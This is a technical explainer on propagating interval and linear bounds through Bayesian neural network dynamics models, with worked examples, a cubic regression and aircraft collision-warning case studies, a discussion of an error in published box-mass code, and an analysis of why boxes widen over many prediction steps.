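# Interval propagation through Bayesian neural network dynamics models: bounding predictions many steps ahead

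## Predicting many steps ahead with an uncertain neural network

A dynamics model is a function that predicts the next state of a system from its present state and the action taken. For a cart on a straight track, the state is its position and velocity, and the action is the force of the motor. Engineers can often derive such a function from physics. Where friction, wear or an unknown load makes the physics unreliable, they instead fit a function, commonly a neural network, to recorded data. Interval propagation computes limits on the fitted network's predictions over a range of starting states and, if the network's weights are uncertain, over a range of weights. The limits take little computation for a single step, but over many steps they tend to widen, sometimes until they are useless.

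### Dynamics models and iterated prediction

The usual form of a dynamics model is

x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)) + v(k)

where x(k) is the state at step k, u(k) is the action and v(k) is random noise. Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, take the noise to be Gaussian, with mean zero and the same spread σ in every coordinate. A policy π chooses the action from the state, so u(k) = π(x(k)). To fit f, an engineer records states, actions and the states that followed, then adjusts the weights to reduce the mean squared difference between predicted and recorded next states. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial on the field, give this as a common training objective.

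This kind of training covers only one step. To predict further ahead, the engineer feeds the model's output back into it. The prediction of x(1) and the action π(x(1)) yield a prediction of x(2), and so on up to the horizon, the number of steps ahead. An error in the first prediction therefore shifts the input to the second. Wright, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Covariance Smoothing of Bayesian Neural Networks for Online Adaptation*, measured how error grows on a simulated cart that balances a hinged pole. Their model's root-mean-square error was 0.082 after one step, 0.707 after five and 1.448 after ten, nearly eighteen times the one-step error. The error of an ordinary network of the same size rose from 0.092 to 1.485. On the Siemens Industrial Benchmark, a noisy simulated plant, their model's error grew about fourfold over ten steps, from 9.0 to 36.3.

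### Bayesian neural networks

An ordinary network has one number for each weight. A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over all of its weights together. The engineer starts with a prior distribution p(w), and Bayes' rule turns it into the posterior, the distribution that takes the training data D into account:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw

Weights that fit the data gain probability at the expense of weights that do not. A prediction then averages over the posterior:

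p(x′ | x, u, D) = ∫ N(x′; f(x, u; w), σ²I) p(w | D) dw

Here f(x, u; w) is the output of the network with weights w, and N is the Gaussian density of the noise, centred on that output. Both integrals are intractable for any network of useful size, as Wright and colleagues note, so in practice "posterior" means an approximation to the true posterior.

Work on bounds often uses one of two approximations to the posterior over the weights. Variational inference (VI) fits a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, by adjusting its means and spreads to minimise a measure of its mismatch with the true posterior. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) produces a finite list of weight vectors from a random walk, guided by equations from mechanics, whose long-run distribution is the true posterior. HMC does not assume a shape for the posterior and becomes exact in the limit of many samples, but it takes much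 more computation than VI.

The posterior describes uncertainty about the weights (epistemic uncertainty), which differs from noise in the system (aleatoric uncertainty). If nobody has weighed the cart's load, the effect of a given push is uncertain, but the load stays the same from one step to the next and more data will reveal it. Gusts of wind are noise, since no amount of past data determines the next one. Yadav, Das and colleagues (2025), in *ARCADE*, prove a version of this difference for a model in which only the last layer is Bayesian. If the system does not change and the data keep exciting every feature of that layer, the spread of its weights shrinks to zero, while the noise variance stays in the prediction. Wright and colleagues also separate measurement error in the training data, which a model should discount, from randomness in the system itself, which it should reproduce.

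The main users of such models are designers of model predictive control. This type of controller simulates possible action sequences over a short horizon, carries out the first action of the best one, and repeats this at the next step. *Integrating Bayesian methods with neural network–based model predictive control* (Karacelik, 2025) reviews Bayesian applications to boilers, ventilation systems, an artificial pancreas, a tendon-driven surgical robot, and video streaming, where the model predicts connection speed. VI is the usual method because it is easy to implement; only two of the studies used sampling. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents planning with a posterior over model parameters as a general scheme for robots. The main alternative is the Gaussian process, a probability distribution placed directly on functions. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control Utilizing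 Bayesian Neural Networks* (Pohlodek, Alsmeier and colleagues, 2023) describes Gaussian processes as limited with larger models and data sets.

Some of these methods have been tested outside simulation. Yadav and colleagues flew a real quadrotor around a figure of eight with a swinging payload that it dropped halfway, and their controller adjusted its cost function according to the predicted variance. Speed is not a major obstacle for small networks. The cart-pole model of Wright and colleagues took under a millisecond to update on each new observation, running on a data-centre graphics processor. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) describes a closely related method that uses an ensemble of probabilistic networks to keep a learning agent within its constraints while it explores. It is less clear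 how much the Bayesian part contributes. Karacelik found the reported gains fragmented and the baselines inconsistent.

### Why the second step is harder than the first

At the first step the input is a known state, and the output is a distribution. At the second step that distribution is the input. The density of x(2) is therefore

p(x(2) | x(0)) = ∫ p(x(2) | x(1), π(x(1)), D) p(x(1) | x(0), π(x(0)), D) dx(1)

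and each factor under the integral is itself an integral over every weight in the network.

A model with a single weight shows why predicting many steps ahead is difficult. Suppose a cart coasts without motor or noise, so that its next velocity is w times its present one, where w is Gaussian with mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.1. If the cart starts at a known velocity of 1 metre per second, its velocity after one step is Gaussian, but its velocity after two steps is a product of two Gaussian quantities, which is not Gaussian. A real network adds layers of nonlinear functions, so the distribution has no closed form even after one step. Wicker and colleagues describe the iterated problem as repeatedly evaluating the network over a distribution that cannot be computed analytically.

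The common response is to approximate. Schoellig and colleagues list linearising the model and matching the first moments among the standard methods, each of which replaces the true distribution at every step with a mean and a covariance. This is often good enough to choose an action, but it can't establish that the cart will miss a wall with probability at least 0.95, because the approximation can overestimate or underestimate that probability. That requires a sound bound, meaning one that the model never violates, which an engineer can get by propagating sets of states instead of approximate distributions. Schoellig and colleagues discuss propagation with ellipsoids, but remark that the regions are often hard to obtain or too conservative in practice.

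### Interval bound propagation with fixed weights

Boxes are the simplest sets to propagate. A box has one interval per coordinate, such as position between 0.9 and 1.1 metres and velocity between 0.1 and 0.3 metres per second. Interval bound propagation (IBP) passes a box through a network layer by layer, so that the final box contains every output the network can produce from inputs in the first box. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) sets out the rules for ordinary networks, whose weights are fixed numbers.

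Write the box as a centre μ and a radius r, with one entry of each per coordinate. A linear layer computes Wx + b. Its output box has

centre Wμ + b and radius |W| r

where |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The centre simply goes through the layer. The radius takes absolute values because, in the worst case, each input sits at whichever end of its interval pushes the output further, and the pushes add up. Next comes the activation function. The common ones never decrease as their input grows, so it is enough to apply the function to the two ends of each interval. The function max(0, z), known as ReLU, turns the interval from −0.2 to 0.4 into the interval from 0 to 0.4. The whole calculation costs about as much as two ordinary passes through the network.

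This example uses the box above, with centre (1.0, 0.2) and radius 0.1 in both coordinates, and a small network that predicts the cart's position half a second later. The network's two hidden units compute ReLU(position + velocity) and ReLU(position − velocity), and its output is 0.75 times the first plus 0.25 times the second.

| Quantity | Centre | Radius | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position + velocity | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 to 1.4 |
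| Position − velocity | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 to 1.0 |
| Next position, by IBP | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 to 1.3 |
| Next position, exact | 1.1 | 0.15 | 0.95 to 1.25 |

Both hidden intervals are positive, so ReLU doesn't change them and the network reduces to position plus half the velocity, which gives the exact range. The IBP range contains the exact range, as it must, but its radius is a third larger. This is because a higher velocity raises one hidden unit and lowers the other, while IBP treats the two units as if they varied independently. For two linear layers, *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) compares the layer-by-layer radius, |W₂||W₁|r, with the exact radius, |W₂W₁|r. The first is never smaller, and it is larger whenever positive and negative contributions cancel in the product. The looseness of a sound bound is the gap between it and the true extreme.

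The looseness of IBP bounds depends on the network. Gowal and colleagues trained image classifiers with the IBP bound as part of the training loss, and the networks adapted until the bound was tight. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) still builds its training objective around IBP, and reports that tighter relaxations have consistently given worse results when used for training. A dynamics model fitted only to reduce prediction error has not been trained to tighten the bound, and any looseness carries over because the output box of each step becomes the input box of the next. In a BNN, the entries of W also need intervals.

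### A range for the weights in a box, or a bound on a probability

With intervals on the weights, IBP can compute an output box that contains the network's output for every state in a given state box and every weight vector in a given weight box. In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) seek guarantees over weight boxes that extend a distance ε either side of each weight's mean. In their work the BNN is the policy and the dynamics are known, but weight boxes suit a dynamics model equally well.

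The restriction to a box is necessary because a Gaussian gives some probability to values arbitrarily far from its mean, so a BNN with Gaussian weights generally has no finite output range that holds with certainty. If w for the coasting cart has mean 0.9 and standard deviation 0.1, the velocity has about a one in a billion chance of rising by more than half in one step. Lechner and colleagues conclude that such networks are usually unsafe by default. They therefore reject any draw of the weights that falls outside a box already proved safe, which changes the posterior so that the guarantee covers every remaining draw.

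A box of weight intervals can contain much less probability than each interval does on its own. An interval of three standard deviations either side of the mean contains 99.7% of the probability for a single Gaussian weight, but for a network of 1,000 independent weights, the box made of such intervals contains only about 7% of the posterior. Widening the intervals to just over four standard deviations either side raises this to 95%, but also widens the output range. An HMC posterior avoids the problem in a narrow sense, because a finite list of weight vectors has a largest and a smallest prediction. In either case, the noise v(k) must still be added, and if it is Gaussian, it has no finite range either.

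The alternative is to bound a probability. In Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, the quantity of interest is the probability that a network drawn from the posterior maps every input in a set T into a set S of safe outputs:

P_safe(T, S) = Prob over w from p(w | D) that f(x; w) ∈ S for all x ∈ T

A lower bound on the probability of safety comes from finding boxes of weights in which interval propagation proves every network safe, then calculating the total posterior probability of the weights in those boxes. Weights outside the boxes count as unsafe even if they are harmless, so the total may underestimate the true probability but cannot exceed it. Earlier sampling methods gave statistical bounds, which have a probability δ of being wrong, whereas the bounds from interval propagation have no such chance of error.

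Over many steps, the corresponding quantity is the reach-avoid probability, the probability that the system enters a goal region within the horizon without first entering an unsafe region. For the cart, this might mean reaching a loading bay within twenty steps without hitting a barrier. Wicker and colleagues compute a sound lower bound on this probability. If the true probability is 0.9, then 0.85, 0.3 and 0 are all sound lower bounds, so a bound's usefulness depends on how close it is to the true value.

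These guarantees bound the true value under the model, which may differ from the value for the real system. Wicker and colleagues state that their results are "valid w.r.t. a specific BNN posterior", and the same holds for every guarantee of this type. Given the same data, VI and HMC can produce different posteriors and so different certified probabilities for the same policy. A bound can also be sound when the posterior describes the system poorly. Schoellig and colleagues illustrate the danger with a car on unknown terrain. The terrain's height follows a cosine curve, and there is a gap in the measurements. A Bayesian regression on matching periodic functions predicted the terrain well across the gap. With the wrong functions, or the wrong settings for a Gaussian process, the predictions were biased and the uncertainty bands were too narrow. Neither model was a BNN, but a BNN depends on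 its prior and architecture in the same way, and interval propagation takes the fitted posterior as given. In the predictive control studies that Karacelik reviewed, most teams had not tested their models far outside the training data, where a certified probability is most likely to be wrong about the real system.

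## One prediction step: a cubic curve and aircraft collision warnings

With fixed weights, IBP tracks only a range of inputs. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2020) extended it to weights that vary within a box. This gave a sound lower bound on P_safe(T, S), the posterior probability that the network maps every input in T to an output in S. The method covers one evaluation of the network. For a dynamics model, this is one time step, with T containing the present states and actions and S the acceptable next states. Methods for longer horizons repeat the calculation at every step.

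### Multiplying an uncertain weight by an uncertain input

Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products together and adds a bias. Suppose a weight lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and its input between −1 and 2. The end points combine in four ways:

0.8 × (−1) = −0.8
1.2 × (−1) = −1.2
0.8 × 2 = 1.6
1.2 × 2 = 2.4

The product therefore lies between −1.2 and 2.4. Values from inside the intervals cannot go further. For any fixed weight, the product is a straight line in the input, so its extremes are at the ends of the input's interval. The same holds for the weight when the input is fixed. Multiplying the two lower ends would have given −0.8 and missed the true minimum, because a negative input makes the largest weight produce the smallest product. For a weight W between W_L and W_U and an input z between z_L and z_U, the general rule is

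smallest product = min(W_L z_L, W_L z_U, W_U z_L, W_U z_U)
largest product = max(W_L z_L, W_L z_U, W_U z_L, W_U z_U)

IBP applies this corner rule to every weight of a unit. It adds the smallest products and the smallest bias to get the unit's lower limit, and the largest products and the largest bias to get the upper limit. It then applies the activation function to both limits, as it does with fixed weights. The limits are exact for a unit in the first layer because each weight and each input occurs only once in the sum. They become loose only in later layers, as they do with fixed weights.

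A network with one input, two hidden ReLU units (A and B) and one output is small enough to show the whole calculation. The input x lies between −1 and 2. The hidden units have no biases, and the output has a bias between −0.1 and 0.1.

| Quantity | Weight | Input to the weight | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A before ReLU | 0.8 to 1.2 | −1 to 2 | −1.2 to 2.4 |
| Unit A after ReLU | | | 0 to 2.4 |
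| Unit B before ReLU | −0.6 to −0.4 | −1 to 2 | −1.2 to 0.6 |
| Unit B after ReLU | | | 0 to 0.6 |
| A's contribution to the output | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 to 2.4 | 0 to 1.44 |
| B's contribution to the output | −0.1 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.6 | −0.06 to 0.18 |
| Output, with bias | | | −0.16 to 1.72 |

The exact range is −0.16 to 1.54. IBP adds the largest contributions of unit A (1.44) and unit B (0.18), even though A is active only when x is positive and B only when x is negative.

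However, most of the width would remain even with exact propagation. With every weight fixed at the middle of its interval, the exact output range is 0 to 1, a width of 1.0. Letting the weights vary within their box increases the exact width to 1.7, and IBP gives 1.88. A smaller weight box would therefore narrow this network's range more than a better propagation method would, but it would contain less of the posterior.

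### Turning weight boxes into a probability

Wicker and colleagues find safe weight boxes by sampling. Their algorithm draws a weight vector from the posterior and builds a box around it. The box's half-width for each weight is a chosen margin times that weight's posterior spread. The algorithm then propagates T and the weight box through the network together. If the output box lies inside S, every network in the weight box is safe, and the algorithm keeps the box. After a set number of draws, it adds up the posterior probability, or mass, of the boxes it kept.

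The mass has a simple formula when the posterior is Gaussian and its weights are independent, which is the usual output of VI. For a box in which weight j runs from l_j to u_j, with posterior mean μ_j and variance Σ_j, it is

P(box) = product over j of ½ [ erf((μ_j − l_j) / √(2Σ_j)) − erf((μ_j − u_j) / √(2Σ_j)) ]

where erf is the error function, a standard function that converts distances from the mean into Gaussian probabilities. Each factor is the probability that one weight falls in its interval. Since the weights are independent, the factors multiply.

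In the small network above, suppose each of the five intervals (four weights and the output bias) extends two standard deviations either side of its mean. Each interval then holds 95.4% of the probability, and the box holds 0.954 to the fifth power, or 79%. If the output must stay below 2, the box passes, and P_safe is at least 0.79. If the output must stay below 1.6, the box fails, because IBP gives an upper limit of 1.72. No network in the box actually exceeds 1.54, so all 79% is safe, but the algorithm adds none of it to the lower bound on P_safe. Smaller boxes might pass and recover some of that probability.

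A wider margin gives each box more mass but makes it less likely to pass the test. A poor choice of margin or an unlucky set of draws lowers the bound, but the bound is still sound.

Boxes around different draws can overlap, so adding their masses can count some weights more than once. Merging two overlapping boxes doesn't generally work either, because their union is usually not a box and the smallest box around both includes weights that no test has covered. In their 2023 extension, Wicker and colleagues handle overlaps with Bonferroni's inequalities. The simplest useful version adds the masses of all the boxes and subtracts the mass of every pairwise overlap. The overlap of two boxes is itself a box, so the error-function formula still applies. The result is exact for two boxes. With many heavily overlapping boxes, the subtraction removes too much and can even produce a negative lower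 bound, which is sound but useless.

P_safe is also stricter than a control engineer may need. Suppose half of the posterior's networks make an unacceptable prediction only at one state, and the other half only at another. For a cart at either state, the chance of an unacceptable prediction is 50%, but P_safe is zero for a state box containing both, because no network is safe throughout the box. Wicker and colleagues prove that P_safe never exceeds the lowest probability of safety at any one input in T. A lower bound on P_safe is therefore also a valid lower bound on the probability of safety for a system that starts from one unknown state in the box, though it may be cautious.

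### What a thousand weights do to the mass of a box

The method's main weakness is the product in the mass formula, which makes a box's mass shrink with every weight added. With 554 independent weights, a box of three standard deviations each way holds about 22% of the posterior, so no lower bound from that box can exceed about 0.22, even if every network in the posterior is safe and the propagation is perfect.

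That figure assumes a box centred on the posterior means, but the algorithm centres its boxes on random draws. The difference between two independent draws of a weight has a standard deviation √2 times that of the weight itself, so an interval of three standard deviations either side of one draw contains another draw 96.6% of the time on average. For 554 weights, a box around a random draw holds about five billionths of the posterior probability on average. Matching the central box's 22% would take over forty million of these boxes, even if none overlapped.

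*Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) makes the same argument in general form. The best single box of a fixed size is centred at the mean, and its mass falls exponentially as the number of weights grows. Adding boxes does not solve the problem, because the number required also grows exponentially. A larger box helps if it still passes the test, which depends on how tight the propagation is.

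### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation (LBP) replaces IBP's constant limits with linear functions of the inputs and weights. A limit such as "at most 1.1x + 0.3" still contains x, so when a later layer combines two units that depend on x, their x terms can cancel.

In an ordinary network, only the activation function needs a linear approximation, because the layers are linear. If the input z to a ReLU lies between −1.2 and 2.4, a common upper limit is the line that joins the ends of the graph, (2/3)z + 0.8. A lower limit can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. The upper line is furthest from the ReLU at z = 0, where the ReLU is 0 and the line is at 0.8.

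In a BNN, the product of weight and input is not linear either. Wicker and colleagues bound it with inequalities that Garth McCormick published in 1976. Neither W − W_L nor z − z_L can be negative, so their product cannot be negative. Multiplying it out and rearranging gives

Wz ≥ W_L z + W z_L − W_L z_L

The same argument with W_U − W and z − z_L gives

Wz ≤ W_U z + W z_L − W_U z_L

Both right-hand sides are linear in W and z because each product in them includes at least one known number. The method applies the inequalities to every weight in a layer, passes the resulting functions through the linear limits on the activation function, and repeats this for the next layer. Finally, it finds the smallest value of the lower function and the largest value of the upper function over the two boxes, which is easy for linear functions.

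A small case shows the gain. Two hidden units compute ax and bx, where x lies between 1 and 2 and the weights a and b each lie between 0.9 and 1.1. Both products are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The output is ax − bx. IBP puts each product between 0.9 and 2.2, and the output between −1.3 and 1.3. McCormick's inequalities give

ax ≤ 1.1x + a − 1.1
bx ≥ 0.9x + b − 0.9

and therefore ax − bx ≤ 0.2x + a − b − 0.2. The right-hand side is largest when x = 2, a = 1.1 and b = 0.9, where it equals 0.4. The lower limit is −0.4 by symmetry. This is the exact range, and IBP's is more than three times as wide. Most of the dependence on x has cancelled, leaving a coefficient of 0.2 where each unit alone had about 1.

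For some products, LBP gives a looser bound than the corner rule. If the weight is between 0.8 and 1.2 and the input is between −1 and 2, LBP's upper inequality is Wz ≤ 1.2z − W + 1.2. The right-hand side reaches 2.8 at z = 2 and W = 0.8, whereas the corner rule gives the exact maximum of 2.4. McCormick's full set includes another upper limit, W_L z + W z_U − W_L z_U, which has a maximum of 2.4, but the 2020 method uses the first inequality everywhere. Wicker and colleagues claim only that LBP usually gives tighter bounds.

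LBP also takes more computation than IBP. For K hidden layers and a largest weight matrix of size n × m, the work for one box grows in proportion to Knm with IBP and K²nm with LBP. *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) applies both approaches to ordinary networks that stand in for physical simulations, using a common software package. It uses IBP because it is simple and needs little memory, and CROWN, a widely used form of LBP, because it gives tighter output ranges, but CROWN needed substantially more memory.

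Propagating bounds over inputs and weights together is also useful outside BNNs. In *Abstract Gradient Training*, Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) bound all the weight vectors that a training run could produce if someone changed, added or removed a limited part of the training data. Their weight box comes from these possible changes instead of a posterior, and they have to propagate it through the gradient calculation and weight update of every training step.

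### The cubic curve

The experiment closest to a dynamics model is a regression problem. Wicker and colleagues drew 50 inputs at random between −4 and 4, cubed them, added Gaussian noise and trained a BNN on the results. They required the prediction to stay within 5 of zero for every input within 0.2 of zero. The lower bound rose as they sampled more weight boxes and as they widened the boxes over the range they tried. LBP always gave a slightly higher bound than IBP.

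They then used LBP to test a BNN with 128 hidden units against requirements along the whole curve. The input intervals extended 0.1 or 0.25 either side of a point, and the allowed output intervals extended 2 or 6 either side. The bounds were higher where the network's prediction was flat.

A low bound on a steep part of the curve may be accurate. Between x = 2.75 and x = 3.25, the cube rises from 20.8 to 34.3, a range of 13.5, which is too large for an output interval 12 wide. A network that has learned the curve must fail that requirement, so P_safe there is close to zero however good the propagation is. From the lower bound alone, we cannot tell this case from one in which most networks are safe but the method fails to prove it.

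An upper bound can separate them, and Wicker and colleagues added one in 2023. A network is unsafe if it maps even one input in T outside S. For each sampled weight vector, their algorithm searches for such an input with an adversarial attack, which follows the network's gradient towards an output outside S. It then propagates that input together with a weight box. If the whole output box lies outside S, every network in the weight box is unsafe. One minus the total mass of these boxes, counting overlaps only once, is an upper bound on P_safe. If the lower bound is 0.1, an upper bound of 0.15 shows that the model is unlikely to meet the requirement, while an upper bound of 0.95 means that a better method might prove a much higher lower bound.

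### Aircraft collision warnings

The other small network in the 2020 experiments produces advisories for pilots. Its four inputs describe the distance and vertical separation between two aircraft and the motion of each. Each of its nine outputs scores one possible advisory, such as "clear of conflict", "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more" or "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more", and the pilot receives the one with the highest score. Wicker and colleagues trained a BNN with 512 hidden units on about 5 million situations in which the previous advisory had been "clear of conflict", and it reached 91% accuracy on test data.

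They checked four properties. The first is that "descend" has the highest score for every situation in a given region, and the second is the same for "climb". The third and fourth are that "descend" and "climb", respectively, never have the highest score in a given box. The results published in 2020 are below, but the probabilities were computed with code later found to contain an error.

| Property | Sampled boxes | IBP bound | IBP time | LBP bound | LBP time |
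|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Descend" always highest | 10,500 | 0.9739 | 136 s | 0.9798 | 723 s |
| "Climb" always highest | 9,000 | 0.9701 | 117 s | 0.9867 | 628 s |
| "Descend" never highest | 2,000 | 0.9999 | 26 s | 0.9999 | 139 s |
| "Climb" never highest | 2,000 | 0.9999 | 26 s | 0.9999 | 148 s |

LBP took five to six times as long as IBP. For the first property, it took about 69 milliseconds per weight box, compared with 13 for IBP. The extra factor of K in LBP's running time makes no difference here because the network has only one hidden layer, but a deeper network would widen the gap.

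When a requirement compares two outputs, Wicker and colleagues tighten the bounds, even with IBP, by subtracting the outputs' weights before the last multiplication. Suppose a hidden unit's value z lies between 1 and 2, the score for "descend" is az with a between 0.9 and 1.1, and the score for "climb" is bz with b between 0.5 and 0.7. Bounding the scores separately gives at least 0.9 for "descend" and at most 1.4 for "climb", which doesn't prove that "descend" scores higher. Subtracting the weights first gives a − b between 0.2 and 0.6, so (a − b)z is at least 0.2 and "descend" always scores higher. The same refinement suits a dynamics model whose requirement combines several state variables, such as a minimum distance between two moving objects.

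The region for each of the first two properties consists of three separate boxes. Wicker and colleagues bound the probability of safety for each box and combine the results by adding the probabilities of failure. If the bound for each box were 0.99, the combined bound would be 0.97.

### The error in the published probabilities

Batten and colleagues found that the code released with the 2020 paper did not calculate the mass of the boxes as the paper describes. The correct order is to multiply the probabilities of all the weights within each box, then add up the boxes. The code instead combined each weight's intervals across all the boxes before multiplying. Batten and colleagues describe the published probabilities as large overestimates but confirm that the method is correct. They also asked two machine-learning researchers to check that part of the code without mentioning the error, and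 both found it.

An example with two weights and two boxes shows the effect. In one box, both weights lie between their means and one standard deviation below. In the other, both lie between their means and one standard deviation above. Each interval holds 34.1% of its weight's probability, so each box holds 11.7% and the two together hold 23.3%. The faulty calculation merges each weight's two intervals into one that runs from one standard deviation below the mean to one above. This interval holds 68.3%, and squaring that gives 46.6%, twice the correct figure. The extra probability belongs to networks with one weight above its mean and the other below, which no test has covered. The overestimation factor doubles with each additional weight, so with ten weights the result would be 512 times the correct figure.

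The aircraft network has 7,177 weights and biases. A box that extends three standard deviations each way from the means holds about four billionths of the posterior probability, so 10,500 boxes of that size together hold at most about 0.004%. For a single box to hold 97%, its intervals would have to extend about 4.6 standard deviations each way, and the propagation would have to prove every network in that box safe. The figures of 0.9739 and 0.9798 are therefore not sound bounds without a recalculation. The error does not affect the running times.

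Batten and colleagues recalculated results for image classifiers, but not for the aircraft network. Wicker and colleagues had reported in 2020 that, for a handwritten-digit classifier with two hidden layers of 512 units, the average lower bound was within 5% of an estimate from 500 sampled networks. Using the corrected code and the box size that gave the best result, Batten and colleagues obtained an average bound of 22% for that network and zero for one with two layers of 1,024 units. They tested networks with a single hidden layer on larger changes to the image, and obtained average bounds of 26% with 128 units, 22% with 256 and 10% with 512. The decline with width fits the exponential loss of mass, although wider layers also make the propagation looser. As a remedy, Batten and colleagues let each box grow until the test fails.

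The 2023 extension includes a larger aircraft study whose figures are also hard to reconcile with the mass formula. Wicker and colleagues divided the inputs of a horizontal collision-avoidance system of 40 BNNs into 1.8 million boxes and reported that P_safe was above 0.98 in 74% of them and below 0.05 in 21%. For each bound, they sampled five weight boxes that extended 2.5 standard deviations in each direction. An interval of that size holds at most 98.8% of one weight's probability, and each network had 125 hidden units and more than a thousand weights. Five weight boxes therefore hold at most 0.002% of the posterior, which cannot support a lower bound of 0.98.

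Posteriors from HMC do not have this difficulty. Wicker and colleagues give each sampled weight vector a box of zero width and propagate only the input box, as in an ordinary network. The lower bound is the share of sampled vectors that pass the test. In the horizontal collision study, computing a bound took an average of 0.073 seconds with HMC and 0.544 seconds with VI.

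## A two-variable system worked by hand: why the bounds grow

The looseness in IBP's bounds carries over from one step to the next and can compound. Even a linear system with two state variables shows how. Its true set of states shrinks at every step, so any growth in the boxes comes from the method.

### The radius from one step to the next

Suppose the model is a single linear layer, x(k+1) = Wx(k), and each weight may differ from its central value in W by up to the matching entry of a matrix D. The state lies in a box with centre c and radius r. Write any weight matrix in the weight box as W + Δ and any state in the state box as c + ρ. Then

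(W + Δ)(c + ρ) = Wc + Wρ + Δc + Δρ

The first term is the new centre. In the worst case the other three terms push in the same direction, by up to |W|r, D|c| and Dr. The new radius is therefore

r(k+1) = (|W| + D) r(k) + D|c(k)|

For a box centred on zero, this agrees with the corner rule. For other boxes, it can be slightly looser, because it extends both ends of an interval by the amount the worse end needs. With a weight between 0.8 and 1.2 and an input between −1 and 2, it gives −1.4 to 2.4, while the corner rule gives −1.2 to 2.4.

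The spectral radius of a matrix, the largest magnitude among its eigenvalues, determines whether repeated multiplication by that matrix grows or shrinks a vector in the long run. The system with central weights contracts if the spectral radius of W is below 1. The growth of the boxes depends instead on |W| + D, and taking absolute values and adding D cannot lower the spectral radius. If the spectral radius of |W| + D is above 1, the boxes can grow without limit even though the system contracts. The recursion also lets the weights change from step to step, whereas a single draw from the posterior keeps them fixed.

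### Twenty steps of a shrinking rotation

Let W be 0.9 times a rotation by 45 degrees:

next x₁ = 0.636 x₁ − 0.636 x₂
next x₂ = 0.636 x₁ + 0.636 x₂

Each step turns the state by an eighth of a circle and brings it 10% closer to zero. The starting set is the square in which both variables lie between −1 and 1. After 20 steps the square has made two and a half turns, so its sides are parallel to the axes again, and its radius is 0.9 to the power 20, or 0.12.

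IBP updates the box's radius (half its width) using |W| instead of W. All four entries of |W| are 0.636, so each step multiplies the radius by 0.9 × √2, or about 1.27. After 20 steps the radius is 124, which is 1,024 times the true radius. The table gives the radius at four steps, along with the results of letting every weight vary by 0.02 and of adding a tanh layer after the linear one. For the true set, the radius is that of the smallest box containing it.

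| Step | True set, exact weights | IBP, exact weights | IBP, weights ± 0.02 | IBP, weights ± 0.02, with tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.31 | 0.86 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 3.34 | 3.90 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 11.2 | 15.2 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 124 | 231 | 0.76 |

The weight uncertainty nearly doubles the final box and can nearly double the true radius after 20 steps, from 0.12 to 0.23. Changing four weights by up to 0.02 each can lengthen the next state by at most 4% of the current state's length, so every step still shrinks the state by at least 6%. After 20 steps, no state is further than 0.41 from zero.

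The tanh column looks much better mainly because tanh outputs always lie between −1 and 1. The box settles at a radius of 0.76, where tanh compresses it exactly as much as the linear layer stretches it, while the true states continue towards zero. A starting box of radius 0.01 would grow to the same 0.76. A ReLU layer happens to stop the growth in this example. It removes all negative values, so from the second step onwards the minus sign in the first equation can no longer raise an upper limit, and both upper limits fall below 0.005 by step 20.

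The problem seen with the rotation also arises in practice. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) describes a digital filter with two state variables whose output settles near 14. The spectral radius of its matrix is 0.95, but replacing each entry with its absolute value raises it to 2.21. An initial interval 0.1 wide grew to 117 after ten steps, about 320,000 after twenty, and a 171-digit number by step 500.

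Shorter time steps can make the growth worse. Zhang and Yap (2026), in *Covers for Initial Value Problem*, give the factor by which a new box widens a square that has turned through an angle θ:

|cos θ| + |sin θ|

For a pure rotation in eight steps of 45 degrees, a width of 0.1 grows to 1.6 after a full circle, which is sixteen times too wide. With sixteen steps of 22.5 degrees the factor is 72, and it approaches 535 as the steps shrink. A dynamics model that predicts every tenth of a second may therefore give wider boxes for the same future time than one that predicts every second.

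Drawing boxes less often can help for the same reason. Two steps of the example rotate a square by a quarter turn and scale its sides by 0.81, so sides that start parallel to the axes end parallel to them. Drawing a new box only every second step therefore gives the exact radius of 0.12. Revol tested this approach on systems with 10 and 100 variables, and it kept the boxes bounded with little extra computation. However, it relies on combining several steps into one matrix, and Revol describes it as specific to this kind of linear problem.

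### Where the extra width comes from

With exact weights and no activation function, all of the excess comes from the wrapping effect, in which a bound grows because each step encloses a tilted or curved set in a new box. After one step, the true set is a square with its corners on the axes, 1.27 from zero. The box extends exactly as far along each axis, so neither interval is too wide, but its area is twice that of the true set, and its corner at (1.27, 1.27) contains no true states. The next step rotates this corner onto an axis, 1.62 from zero, while the true set reaches only 0.81.

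The dependency problem occurs when a variable appears more than once in a calculation and interval arithmetic treats each appearance as a separate variable. Neher, Jackson and Nedialkov (2005) illustrate it in *On Taylor model based integration of ODEs* with x/(1 + x) for x between 1 and 2. The exact range is 1/2 to 2/3, but dividing the interval for x by the interval for 1 + x gives 1/3 to 1. Rewriting the expression as 1 − 1/(1 + x), in which x appears once, gives the exact range.

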